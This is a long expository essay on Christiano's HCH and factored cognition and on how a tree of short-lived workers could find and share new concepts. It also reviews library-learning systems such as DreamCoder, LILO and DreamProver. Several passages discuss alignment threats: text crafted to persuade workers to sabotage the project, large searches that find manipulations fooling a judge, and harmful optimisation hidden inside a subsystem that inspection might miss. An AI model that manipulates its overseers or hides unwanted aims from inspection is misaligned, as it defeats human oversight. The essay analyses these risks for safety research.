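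The other reason to keep messages short is safety. Some text might persuade a well-meaning worker to stop helping, perhaps through a threat or a clever but mistaken argument that she should sabotage the project. Giving the same text to ten copies of her wouldn't help, because they would probably all fall for it. A short message leaves less room for such text, and people can test a larger share of the possible short messages in advance. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions, drawn more or less at random, would include no successful attack on a careful person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30 questions.

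These numbers leave very little room for a definition. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million two-word phrases and 10^28 seven-word phrases. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano described "low-bandwidth" workers as people who each get less than 100 bits of input, which is also about seven words. "Colour the squares alternately black and white" just fits, but the rule of use and the cue do not, and neither does any definition of curved spacetime.

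A longer definition could still be sent using pointers. In a scheme called meta-execution, a worker sees something like "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and #2 may itself point to a first letter followed by the rest of a word. Ought suggests that if reading a whole text would make a worker malfunction, the tree might avoid this by analysing the text in pieces.

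A worker who sees a definition only in pieces may not learn the concept from it. Christiano accepted a similar loss for translation. A tree with bounded messages would translate French less well than one person could, because no worker would ever see a whole sentence. He thought this might be tolerable if the tree could learn to make good use of outside sources, such as dictionaries and human translators. Outside sources can't supply a concept that nobody has invented yet, however.

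### Messages that spread because people repeat them

The chain of ancestors also favours whatever people like to repeat. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores her question and answers that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. Workers above will drop most such messages. But if one worker in a million writes one, a tree of 1.1 billion workers contains about 1,100 of them, and the workers above will pass on those they find hardest to ignore.

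Small differences in a message's appeal matter a great deal over a long chain. Eight workers have to repeat a message for it to get from the bottom of the ten-level tree to the top. If each repeats it half the time, it arrives once in 256 attempts. If each repeats it nine times out of ten, it arrives about 43% of the time, which is 110 times as often. These odds are the same whether the message is true or false. A useful definition that takes ten minutes to appreciate could easily reach the top less often than a catchy one that explains nothing.

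In the same discussion, Christiano listed this "memetic" selection among the pressures that could turn a group of well-meaning workers against its purpose. He said he was struggling with it but believed there were plausible ways to deal with it. Yudkowsky had raised a related worry. He expected that if the tree as a whole came to search for whatever its members approve of, it would find ways to manipulate them, since a person who lives for one day is not hard to fool. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful search without intending to, and that his method works only if the tree can become more capable without such a search.

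Copies of a single person want the same thing and have no careers to protect, so they probably distort messages much less than people in an ordinary organisation, who exaggerate to get credit or promotion. But selection among messages doesn't depend on motives. If an honest worker is a little too pleased with her own idea and leaves out the case where it failed, her message is more likely to spread.

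A better defence is that the tree has plenty of workers to check arguments. Before a worker passes on a surprising argument, she can ask one helper to look for errors, another to make the best case against it, and others to examine single steps without knowing where the argument leads. Christiano thought such checks could probably control the selection of bad messages, because they apply to groups as well as individuals, but he found the problem confusing and thought researchers lacked good tools for analysing it.

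Checking works particularly well for mathematical concepts. A definition that meets the logicians' conditions is at worst useless, however many workers repeat it, and a rule of use can include a pointer to its proof. The cue is easier to exaggerate, because "try this on any board puzzle" has no proof, but a worker can test it by giving ten copies of herself ten puzzles with the colouring and another ten copies the same puzzles without it. An exaggerated cue would waste workers' time, but it wouldn't make them believe that a knight's tour exists when it doesn't.

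Fewer of these checks are available for questions like what would make a policy fair, or which of two theories of consciousness is more plausible. A new concept in such a field may be valuable because it changes which considerations a reader notices and which arguments she finds convincing, but a manipulative text would have the same effect. If the designers keep messages short enough to prevent that effect, they will probably exclude many useful concepts too. If they allow longer messages, they have to rely on the workers to tell a helpful change of mind from a harmful one, and the helpers who check the text will have to read enough of it to be open to the same influence.

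## What if the idea is too large for any worker to learn in its lifetime?

A definition that reaches the right worker is useless if her lifetime ends before she understands it. Yudkowsky expected this to happen with advanced ideas, and he thought a tree could overcome the problem only if its workers carried out a process that none of them understood. Christiano thought the workers could divide the understanding among themselves.

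### Yudkowsky's test

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that Christiano's kind of system couldn't pass. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky answered with an example of clever workers who live for one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic, and each can get as far as understanding algebra before the day ends. He asked how a system of such workers could ever invent Hessian-free optimization.

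Training a neural network means adjusting a very large number of settings to reduce its error. It helps to know how steeply the error rises or falls as each setting changes, and how those slopes change. The full table of these changes in slope, called the Hessian, is too large to write down, so Hessian-free optimization calculates only the table's effect in one direction at a time and uses the results to choose the next adjustment.

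Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because he wanted an idea without an everyday metaphor, though he admitted that nobody used the method any more. Someone who has never studied calculus can get some feeling for a second derivative, the rate at which a rate of change is changing, by thinking about acceleration. But he saw no metaphor that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for that person to use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

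Yudkowsky also ruled out passing the test by having the workers run an advanced AI program that somebody gave them. Workers who can follow rules could do this by operating a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time by fixed rules and can in principle run any program. The program could then do the inventing. The workers' own intelligence would contribute nothing, and Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine.

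Christiano replied that experiments were the obvious way to settle the matter. He didn't plan to run this one, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought trees could do things that seemed even harder to him. A comment in the thread predicted good demonstrations within a year or two.

### Using the method and inventing it

Parts of Hessian-free optimization are easier than the name suggests. Suppose a network has only two settings, x and y, and its error is x² + 3xy + 5y². The slope for each setting is how fast the error rises as that setting rises. Calculus gives a slope of 2x + 3y for x and 3x + 10y for y. When x and y are both 1, the slopes are 5 and 13. Raising x to 2 changes them to 7 and 16. The differences, 2 and 3, are the Hessian's entries for a change in x, so we can find those entries without writing out the whole Hessian.

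A network with a million settings has a Hessian with a trillion entries. But subtracting the million slopes before a small step from the million slopes after it is enough to find the Hessian's effect in the direction of the step. A million workers who know only arithmetic could do one subtraction each.

Christiano made a general argument along these lines in the comments. Yudkowsky had once offered calculus as an example of knowledge that a tree couldn't spread among its workers. Christiano answered that knowledge people can formalize can't be an example, because workers can easily divide up the formal version. On his account, intuition lets an expert quickly reach conclusions that would take a long time to derive formally. A tree has plenty of time, so it can work through the formal version.

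He seems to be right about using calculus. To find the lowest value of x² − 6x + 11, a worker can apply a written rule that turns the expression into 2x − 6, find that this is zero when x is 3, and put 3 back into the original expression to get 2. If she knows algebra, she can check the answer without trusting the rule by rewriting the expression as (x − 3)² + 2, which never falls below 2.

It is less clear that the argument covers inventing calculus. Newton and Leibniz were using calculus in the 1600s, long before mathematicians settled on its modern definitions in the 1800s. A worker who knows only arithmetic and receives two lists of numbers has no particular reason to subtract one from the other. Somebody must first see that a change in slope is worth knowing, and that she can get it without the table.

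### Half a theory each

Christiano also suggested a way for a tree to hold a theory that no worker knows in full. For example, a theory might consist of two conditions, A and B, that only the real world meets together. One worker would take charge of A and another of B.

Special relativity, Einstein's theory of how space and time look to people in motion, is a convenient test because it follows from two principles. Principle A is that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed in a straight line. Principle B is that everyone measures the same speed for light. Together they imply that moving clocks run slow, but neither implies this alone.

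Give B to one worker and ask her about a clock that ticks when a pulse of light crosses the gap between two mirrors. The clock flies past her sideways at three-fifths of the speed of light. While the light travels 5 units along a slanting path, the clock moves 3 units, so by Pythagoras's theorem the mirrors are 4 units apart. In an identical clock standing beside her, the light has only those 4 units to travel. Since the light has the same speed in both clocks, the moving one takes 1.25 times as long to tick. (She has to assume that motion doesn't change the gap between the mirrors, which another worker could derive from A.)

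She reports that a light clock moving at this speed runs slow by a factor of 1.25. The worker with A has never thought about the speed of light, but she can use the report. If a traveller's wristwatch did not slow down by the same factor, the traveller would see it fall out of step with the light clock and could tell that she was moving. According to A, she cannot tell that from anything inside her cabin. So the wristwatch and every other clock slow down too.

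The workers have divided up a real piece of physics here. Neither held the whole theory, but each understood their own step, and one sentence connected the two. But somebody had to think of the light clock and ask the worker with B about it. The method would also have worked badly if each step on A's side had needed several new facts from B's side, because the workers would have had to exchange so much that each was learning the other's half.

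### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a note

Another commenter objected that a person in the middle of a hard search has a "wide" state. She knows where she is, where she has been, and what she concluded there about where to go next. Sometimes all of this fits into a compact record. The commenter's example was the simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its wood and labour. One table of numbers holds everything the algorithm needs for its next step, so a worker can update the table and hand it on.

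The commenter expected the most interesting scientific and engineering problems to be different. A scientist might need her whole week to digest what others had done so far, leaving no time to add to it. The next scientist would then spend her week on the same material.

Christiano answered that the plan was to spread such knowledge across many workers, and that whether this can be done is an open question. He asked for particular examples from modern science of understanding that a group of short-lived people couldn't hold between them and use to answer the questions a long-lived person could answer. The exchange ends without an example.

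The simplex algorithm suggests that size alone isn't the problem. In each update, a cell's new value depends on at most four of the old numbers, so workers could update a table with a billion cells even if each of them saw only four numbers. By contrast, a scientist's sense that a line of research has gone stale may depend on hundreds of details at once, and she may be unable to tell anyone which details matter or how she combines them. The commenter's worry is serious if such judgements are essential to new ideas, but Christiano is probably right if scientists could usually explain them with enough effort. Neither had evidence about how often each condition holds.

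### A week or ten minutes

Much of the disagreement may depend on how long a worker's lifetime is. A third commenter doubted that a tree could work out how to upload a human mind to a computer. The commenter thought this would take the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning, and that the tree would have to build up new knowledge along the way. In the commenter's view, that could happen only if the workers became "human transistors", people who carry out tiny steps of a larger thinking process without understanding it.

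Someone replied by asking whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. They could imagine exceptions, such as problems that need unusual creativity or complex concepts that people have to handle intuitively. But research on uploading seemed to them to divide up well, because different people could consider different approaches, check an approach against different constraints, or compare a hypothesis with different observations.

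The commenter largely conceded the point and found it plausible that large teams of scientists, each working for a week, could reproduce any intellectual progress humans have made. But the commenter did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became human transistors.

The commenter's explanation for this was the time it takes to catch up. A scientist who needs a day or two to absorb what others have found can do so within a week and still have most of the week left to add something. If she has only ten minutes, she never catches up. The total amount of thinking can't explain the difference, because ten million people with ten minutes each have nearly 10,000 times as long, between them, as one person with a week. The commenter compared the problem to a story on the blog Slate Star Codex about alchemists whose progress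 is limited by how long they live, and who partly get around this by condensing what they know for the next generation. The commenter hadn't thought carefully about the ten-minute figure and was ready to revise it.

An obvious solution is to give workers longer lives. Yudkowsky was much more comfortable with a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he believed "could do nice things". But the trained model needs human examples to imitate, and he understood from Christiano that there wouldn't be enough of them if each took a month to produce. A million examples would take about 2,700 years of human labour if each took a day, and about 83,000 years if each took a month.

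### An exercise halfway through a textbook

In a 2018 presentation, Ought raised a related difficulty with its own project, in which it planned to give each worker 15 minutes. A student who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually solved many easier ones, and from them she has learned concepts and habits that no single page contains. A worker who opens the book at that exercise hasn't had that practice and has only 15 minutes.

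An exercise from the start of a course in abstract algebra is to show that a group is commutative if every element is its own inverse. A group is a collection of things that one can combine in pairs, according to a few rules. One element, the identity, changes nothing when combined with another. Two elements are inverses if combining them gives the identity, and the group is commutative if the order of combination never matters.

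The solution takes two lines. If a and b are elements, then ab is too, so abab is the identity. Adding an a in front and a b behind gives aababb, which equals ab because the abab in the middle changes nothing. But aa and bb also cancel, leaving ba, so ab and ba are the same.

A student with some practice will probably try treating ab as a single element, because that has worked before. The definitions allow this move, but a student wouldn't think of it from the definitions alone. A tree could try many moves and keep the one that works, and it would soon succeed on an exercise this short. Trying everything takes far longer on later exercises, which depend on a great many such habits.

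Ought wasn't sure how to replace practice with something written. It suggested starting by turning the relevant parts of the book into detailed structures of pointers that record what each statement means, so that workers could later ask whether one statement implies another. Ought acknowledged that this resembles early AI research, which tried to write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules and mostly failed. It hoped to do better because, like Christiano, it could accept enormous amounts of computation. More computation helps if the written version is merely long, but it won't be enough if nobody knows how to write down what practice teaches.

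### A toy model of reading time

A toy model with invented numbers shows how catching up reduces the time left for work. A worker lives for 15 minutes, spends three minutes learning each unfamiliar definition, and spends the rest of her life on the problem. The last column of the table shows how many workers are needed to complete a total of one hour's work on the problem, if each can continue from the last without losing any more time.

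| Unfamiliar definitions | Minutes left for the problem | Workers needed for an hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | no number is enough |

The exercise about groups uses four terms (group, identity, inverse and commutative), so a worker who didn't know them would have three minutes left to find the proof. With a fifth term she would have no time left, and a billion more workers like her wouldn't help. Someone with an eight-hour day could learn all five and have seven and three-quarter hours left. The model therefore supports the commenter's claim that long-lived workers can succeed where any number of short-lived ones fail.

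Grouping several definitions under a new one can change this. Suppose someone defines a term that covers all five and adds a few rules for using it, and a worker can learn the term and its rules in three minutes. If the rules are all she needs, she has 12 minutes left for the problem, where before she had none. If she also has to read the five original definitions, she is worse off, because she now has six things to read instead of five.

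Grouping four definitions under a new term involves a trade-off. Without the term, every worker has three minutes left to work. With it, she has 12 minutes if the term's rules are enough and none if she also has to read the four definitions. On average, grouping leaves more working time as long as fewer than three-quarters of the workers need to read the definitions. How many do depends mainly on the quality of the rules. Definitions grouped only because they appear in the same chapter will have few useful rules, so workers will often have to read the definitions anyway.

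The worker who writes a new definition also has only 15 minutes. She can read four definitions and spend her last three minutes writing one that covers them. Sixteen such workers could turn 64 basic definitions into 16, four more could turn those into four, and one more could produce a single term. Each of these 21 workers would read only four definitions. In this model, an idea can therefore depend on any number of basic definitions.

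A worker's lifetime limits how many unfamiliar parts it can consider together. Suppose the limit is four, and an idea makes sense only to someone who has all five of its parts in mind. If no two, three or four of those parts form a useful smaller idea, no worker can reach the whole idea, however large the tree. This is a more exact version of the obstruction that Christiano found most interesting, a concept slightly too complicated for any single copy. Mathlib's entries are short, and some rest on hundreds of layers of earlier ones, which suggests that a lot of mathematics can be divided into small groups once someone has found good groupings. But the mathematicians who found them had years to do it, and could keep far more than four definitions in mind.

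The three minutes are also generous. Yudkowsky's workers need their whole day to learn algebra, so a worker who learns it has no time left to use it. She would instead have to follow rules for manipulating equations without understanding why they work, which is the kind of work Yudkowsky objected to.

### Skills that exist only in a trained brain

Some knowledge may be impossible to pass on in pieces. This is provable for the random rule in Christiano's artificial obstruction, which a person can apply only after hearing a whole string of bits at one bit per second.

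In a procedure that lasts three seconds, the person can hear at most three bits, so the procedure can use the rule for at most 14 strings: two with one bit, four with two bits and eight with three. Suppose a system has the complete list of those 14 answers, and we amplify it by letting the person work with copies of it for three seconds. The person still hears at most three bits, so they can only apply the rule to strings whose answers are already on the list. The copies also use only the list. The amplified system therefore has no answers from the rule beyond those 14, and the same reasoning applies to every later round.

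The list doesn't determine the answer for 0110. Two people could have rules that agree on all 14 shorter strings and differ on that one, and no arrangement of three-second conversations would reveal the difference. Asking one copy about 01 and another about 10 doesn't help, because in a random rule the answer for a string is unrelated to the answers for its halves. The same argument applies to a procedure that lasts a whole day, except that the limit rises from three bits to 86,400.

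A rule with some structure, by contrast, can let workers split up the string. Suppose the person's rule gives 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it doesn't. One worker reports that 01 has an odd number of ones, another reports the same of 10, and a third concludes from these reports that 0110 has an even number. Strings of any length can be split this way.

How much the obstruction matters depends on what the rule is for. *Capability amplification* points out that if the bits are meaningless, any other random bits would do just as well. If they record what the person values, Christiano thought the loss tolerable, because a system with only a rough understanding of human values could still avoid doing anything terrible, stay under human control and learn more about those values later. The obstruction matters most if the rule helps people act effectively, for example by making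 accurate predictions, because a system without it might lose out to a competitor that had it.

A scientist's trained judgement could be a rule of this kind. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano credited Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, with pointing out the argument. A person who has learned to do something may have a good method stored in her brain that she can use only on the kind of input she learned from. For a scientist, that input might be a whole hypothesis, which she has to hold in her head before she can apply her training to it. If a tree showed each worker only one piece of the hypothesis, the workers would never use that training.

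Christiano accepted that a tree can't recover such a skill by asking about it in pieces. It would have to relearn the skill from scratch, and if the skill depends on facts about the world, it would have to get those facts from the world. In a similar example from Ought, a person can usually tell at once whether two sentences in her own language contradict each other, but if none of the workers know the language, the tree would have to work out the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its parts. Ought expected finding the right way to divide up this task to be much harder than the task itself.

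Christiano cared about whether people never trained in a skill could still work out how to do what the skill does, given unlimited help from copies of themselves. He expected people to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person had very little time. Yudkowsky saw no guarantee of this. He imagined a neural network that plays Go a little better if it runs for longer but stops improving after a while. Training a second network to imitate the result of a long run, and then running that one for even longer, won't produce a champion, because the network gets no outside feedback on whether its play is improving. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

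Hessian-free optimization is one of the easier cases because anyone can use arithmetic to check whether a training method makes the network's error fall faster. Workers might therefore recognize a good method without understanding why it works.

### Do the workers' good intentions still count?

HCH appealed to people in AI alignment partly because it consists of humans, and they can choose humans who mean well. Yudkowsky argued that the workers' good intentions might make no difference if the tree produces an idea that none of them understand.

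Yudkowsky compared the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in the room and follows written instructions for handling Chinese characters, and people outside receive sensible replies in Chinese. Searle wanted to show that following the rules doesn't give the man any understanding of Chinese. Yudkowsky concluded instead that the room as a whole can understand something its occupant doesn't, and that the occupant has no influence over the room. For example, he can't express his own taste in food when the room orders dinner.

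The same would be true of good people operating a Turing machine. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they felt morally obliged to wouldn't help. They couldn't tell whether the machine was using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil, because they wouldn't understand the method or the plans that relied on it.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and said he had never argued that they do. He still thought the danger was a harmful search. He wanted to start with weak workers that contain no harmful search, combine them into more capable ones without introducing one, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the danger, he replied that he had been describing a goal.

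On this account, workers don't have to understand everything, but they must be able to find a harmful search. If the tree adopts a theory only because it predicts well, and nobody knows what goes on inside it, the calculation that makes the predictions might contain something with aims of its own. Christiano answered that anything planning to subvert the tree would have to think about how to do it, and that workers could detect those thoughts if they could divide up the job of understanding them. His defence against ideas that workers don't understand therefore depends on factored cognition working for at least one hard task, inspecting the reasoning of other people or machines.

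Yudkowsky illustrates why inspection is hard with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. One can easily check that it works by running it on many cubes, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. A worker could understand what she wanted the program for and still miss the signals. Christiano hoped to handle such cases by having a more capable system, with access to the weaker one's workings, look for unwanted effects, though he considered this a hard problem too.

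Unlike transistors, most workers would probably understand some of what they were doing. In the relativity example, both workers understood their own step, and either could have objected to a bad one. Another commenter compared the tree to a company, whose executives know the overall plan but depend on middle managers for the details. Companies do things that no employee could do alone, and in the commenter's view they go only moderately wrong. A tree could be safer in the same way if the workers near the top had a rough but accurate picture of the whole. But it may be hard to give someone who doesn't know calculus even a rough picture of an idea as remote from everyday experience as Hessian-free optimization.

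### Bob, the table and the manual

The AI safety researcher William Saunders thought that people were trusting HCH for the wrong reason, and described three ways to picture it.

Saunders starts with the picture most people probably have first. A man called Bob works on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. He reads a question, thinks briefly, asks other people like him smaller questions and writes an answer. One might trust the system because Bob means well, reasons as humans do and writes in ordinary language that others can monitor. Saunders found this incomplete because, as the system grew, Bob and the others might hand over control to an unsafe computation, perhaps without noticing.

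In another version of HCH, a research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions, which they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they write the smaller questions to ask and simple code for combining the replies. The "human" in HCH is then only a lookup in this table. Bob's good intentions no longer play a part, so any reason to trust the system has to come from the team's knowledge of AI safety, their proofs and their tests.

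A complete table would be too large to write, so in the remaining picture Alice's team instead writes a manual and trains Bob to follow it. Saunders compared this to training a person to translate any ten-word English sentence into German, even though nobody could list all the translations. The team also studies how people like Bob behave after reading the manual.

The table and the manual partly answer the worry about human transistors. Bob may not know what the whole system is doing, but Alice's team designed his part and can explain why it is safe. Wei Dai objected that this gives up some of the appeal of Christiano's approach. Its supporters had hoped to avoid relying on researchers to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance, which a table would require. Bob can still use some judgment when he follows a manual. For instance, he can answer a question that contains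 a typo, where a table might fail. But if he sees only a few words at a time, he can't notice or correct much.

New concepts make this harder. Alice's team can't define a term the tree hasn't invented yet, so the manual can only give general instructions for checking unfamiliar terms. Bob could follow these for special relativity or Hessian-free optimization without having heard of either, but the instructions would be little help with a sound idea that had dangerous uses. To recognize those uses, Bob would need to partly understand what the idea makes possible, and he may not live long enough to do so.

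## How could a tree find a good definition in the first place?

The domino puzzle became easy once a worker thought of colouring the squares, but nothing in the tree made her think of it. To find concepts reliably, workers need a procedure they can follow before anyone has the idea. Christiano suggested generating a huge number of candidates and checking them. Ought suggested treating the choice of approach as a separate question. Researchers who build programs that write other programs look for patterns that recur in solved problems and name those patterns.

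### Many proposals and a judge

In a comment on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano considered cases where a person solves a problem with "a stroke of creative insight". He thought a tree could imitate this by brute force. It would generate a great many candidate solutions, perhaps by sampling the kinds of suggestion that people make, and evaluate each one. One worker can come up with the idea by chance, as long as another recognises it.

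Suppose one suggestion in a million is a good definition, and ten million workers make one suggestion each. The tree can expect about ten good definitions, and the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 20,000. Now suppose a judge recognises every good definition but wrongly passes one bad one in 10,000. Although she is very accurate by ordinary standards, she passes about a thousand bad definitions along with the ten good ones. To improve that ratio, the tree needs better judging rather than more suggestions, since a hundred million suggestions would give her about a hundred good definitions and still lead her to pass about 10,000 bad ones.

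A second judge helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. But the judges are copies of one person, so a bad definition that fools one will probably fool the others. It would be better to follow the first judgement with a different kind of check, such as giving each surviving definition to 20 workers and seeing whether it helps them solve anything. For the 1,010 survivors, this takes about 20,000 workers, far fewer than the ten million who made the suggestions.

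Copies of one person may also make the same suggestion when they get the same question. A commenter objected that a brute-force search needs a way to assign workers different candidates and cover the whole range, which isn't always possible. Christiano replied that one can pick candidates at random. For instance, the tree could give each worker a few random words or features of the board to start from.

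The one-in-a-million figure matters much more. Workers writing seven random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need about 10^28 attempts to produce a particular seven-word instruction for colouring the squares. People's suggestions are far better than random words, but nobody knows how much better. A worker who has played chess might suggest the colouring quite often, while one who has never seen calculus may have practically no chance of suggesting curved spacetime.

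Intermediate ideas can help a tree find an unlikely concept. Suppose a concept takes three steps, and each has a one in a thousand chance of occurring to a worker who knows the previous ones. The chance that someone guesses all three at once is one in a billion. But if the tree can recognise each step as progress, it can search for them one at a time. About 5,000 suggestions give it a 99% chance of finding a step, so 15,000 will probably be enough for all three. This requires the judge to recognise a useful idea before it has solved the original problem, which is harder than recognising a solution.

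Training could also improve the suggestions from one round to the next. A model trained on many small searches may learn which beginnings tend to succeed. In a larger search, a worker could ask it how likely each beginning is to succeed and try the promising ones first. This helps only if what the model learned is useful for making such estimates. It may instead have learned a trick for short problems that no worker can inspect or extend to longer ones.

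### Proposals that fool the judge

Christiano saw a danger in his own suggestion, because a large search for whatever a judge approves of might turn up an attack on the judge.

Suppose one suggestion in ten million would convince any of the judges, whatever its merits. A search through 10,000 suggestions has a one in a thousand chance of finding such a text, but a search through ten million would find one on average. If the tree adopts the suggestion with the highest score, that text may score higher than all ten good definitions. So a larger search can give a worse result when the judging stays the same.

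Christiano pointed out that the judging process can be much larger than the search. If ten million workers make suggestions, a billion could examine them. Whether this makes the judging secure depends on how well workers can divide it up, and he was most interested in whether they could divide it while each saw very little text. He agreed that his proposal only reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely evaluating one.

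The commenter preferred a guided search to brute force, partly for safety. People who choose where to look can avoid dangerous candidates that a brute-force search would consider. But they need some idea of where the good candidates are, and they may not have one if the tree lacks the concept.

Reducing the problem to evaluation helps most in mathematics, where a bad definition that passes the logicians' checks only wastes time.

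### Asking what approach to take

A worker can ask how to find a definition instead of guessing at one directly. Ought proposed that a worker stuck on a problem should first ask, "What approach should we take to problem #1?" She then asks for the result of applying the answer, #2, to #1. She can spend as much of her budget as she likes on the first question, and Ought expected that a larger budget could change the approach radically. She can also ask how to look for approaches.

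For the domino puzzle, a helper might suggest giving every square a number so that each domino covers a total of zero. Another worker can carry this out without insight. She writes 1 in a corner. The squares next to it must contain −1, because a domino could cover the corner and either of them. Their other neighbours must contain 1, and she continues across the grid until she has drawn a chessboard, with 1 for black and −1 for white. The short proof then works as before, because the two missing corners contain the same number.

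The same approach leads to the colouring for the knight's tour, where any two squares a knight's move apart must add up to zero.

With this approach, routine work produces the colouring, and a tree that has never heard of chessboards could find it. But a helper still had to suggest the approach. If she couldn't, her parent could ask a more general question, such as how people show that something is impossible. A good answer is to look for a quantity that no allowed move can change. Answers at this level apply to many problems, so workers are more likely to know them already, and a cache can reuse them. They also leave more work to do, because the tree still has to work out which quantity to try.

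The questions can't become more general forever. At some level, a worker has to rely on what she knew when she started, or try things and see what happens. Ought wanted workers to reason about good ways to divide up a problem because it didn't expect them to always see one directly. Meta-questions give them more chances to find one, but don't guarantee success.

### Naming what keeps coming up

A tree might also get the colouring from easier problems. A bishop in chess moves diagonally, so each step changes both its row number and its column number by one. Their sum changes by two or stays the same. Workers answering many questions about where bishops can go would independently keep writing "row plus column is even". Someone who read all their answers could notice the repeated property and name it.

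Computer scientists call the automatic version of this "library learning". *babble* (2022) describes it as compressing a collection of programs by moving their common parts into reusable functions. In its example, a single function that draws a polygon of any size makes three short drawing programs more concise.

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) scores a possible new function in a simple, standard way, by multiplying its size by the number of programs that contain it. The table applies this score to invented solutions to bishop problems. The last column also accounts for the symbols added by writing the definition once and by using the new name, at one symbol per use.

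| Candidate | Symbols | Solutions containing it | Score | Symbols saved after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row + column | 3 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| even(row + column) | 4 | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| one long calculation | 12 | 1 | 12 | −1 |

The best candidate in the table is the concept of a black square. The long calculation occurs only once, so naming it adds more length than it saves. For this reason, *babble* requires a useful function to occur at least twice. Real collections contain far more candidates than this table. Hernandez Cano and colleagues proved that finding the best single function is NP-complete even in a very simplified setting. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, so practical systems use shortcuts.

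A good name also makes the next search easier. Suppose a program takes eight steps with ten options at each, so there are 100 million possible programs. If a new function replaces four of those steps, the program takes only five steps with 11 options at each, which leaves about 161,000 possibilities. A concept found on easy problems can therefore make harder ones feasible to solve, and their solutions may contain new patterns to name.

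DreamCoder, an influential system from 2021, works this way. According to *LILO* (2023), DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its tasks in a "wake" phase, then moves shared parts of those programs into a library in a "sleep" phase. The library then guides the next search. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) introduced Stitch, another method for finding the shared parts. Stitch's libraries compressed the programs about as well as DreamCoder's, and often better, when both systems learned the same number of functions.

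LILO combines Stitch with a language model that proposes programs and writes documentation for the new functions. This documentation is similar to the rules of use and cues that a worker needs along with a definition. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in all three areas where the researchers tested it, and one of the concepts it learned was that of a vowel. The language model's training data certainly covered vowels, so LILO didn't discover the concept without outside help, but it did select the concept for the library and write it down in a reusable form.

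#### Choosing names for problems still to come

Compression can find only patterns in what people or programs have already been doing. If workers solve small domino puzzles by trying every position, their solutions are long lists of cases that never mention whether row plus column is even, so compressing them won't reveal the colouring. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a way around this, by checking whether any library would allow some solution to each problem, even if nobody has found that solution yet. Such a library could include the colouring, but the search has to find the vocabulary and the solutions together.

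Compression may also lead a tree to name the wrong concept. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) points out that compression can favour a specific function over a more general one that saves less space on the tasks solved so far. For example, workers who have only seen chess problems about bishops might name a rule about bishop moves and never name the squares.

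People seem to be good at avoiding this mistake. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build a series of patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from basic shapes and operations. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse later. In one experiment, each group of four patterns shared a hidden shape, and saving that shape was a better strategy than building each pattern from an earlier one. The most frequently saved helpers shortened the whole series, including patterns still to come, more than helpers chosen by compressing past solutions or by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting.

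This is encouraging because a tree's workers could be people with the same talent. But each participant worked through the whole series and could notice how the targets were changing, which an HCH worker who sees only one target can't do. Using this talent would require showing some workers a sample of the tree's problems, perhaps through pointers to different branches, and asking them what would be worth naming.

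#### Libraries of lemmas

Several systems now apply library learning to proofs. One of them, *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), resembles a tree with a shared glossary. It starts with an empty library and about 100 training problems in an area of mathematics. When a language model can't prove a theorem directly, it sketches a proof and turns the gaps into smaller theorems. The system later groups these smaller theorems by meaning and asks the model for a general lemma that would help with each group. It keeps only suggestions that resemble a theorem in the group, don't duplicate an existing lemma and have a proof that a computer can check. It also drops lemmas that later proofs rarely use, so the library stays below 100 entries and fits into every request to the model.

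Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, DreamProver solved 181 of 303 test problems in inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. Hilbert, an earlier system that splits theorems into parts but doesn't keep lemmas from one problem to the next, solved 136 with the same model, even though it could split theorems more deeply. The results suggest that a small, well-chosen library of lemmas helps. But most of DreamProver's lemmas are well-known theorems, so the results are little evidence about finding concepts that nobody has had before.

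A growing library doesn't help automatically, either. LEGO-Prover, an earlier system, also stored lemmas for reuse. Zhang and colleagues cite a later analysis that found no clear evidence that LEGO-Prover reused them effectively, or that it solved more problems when the researchers controlled for computation. A tree should therefore check how often later workers use its definitions, and whether they do better with them, before treating a full glossary as progress.

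*VeriBase* (2026) notes that writing programs that provably work as intended requires both a library of reusable functions and reusable theorems about what those functions do. A new definition in a tree likewise needs rules for its use, so workers should look for the definition and its rules together.

### Judging a definition before anyone has used it

All these methods produce a list of candidates, and somebody has to choose among them. Recent evidence suggests that choosing is harder for definitions than for theorems.

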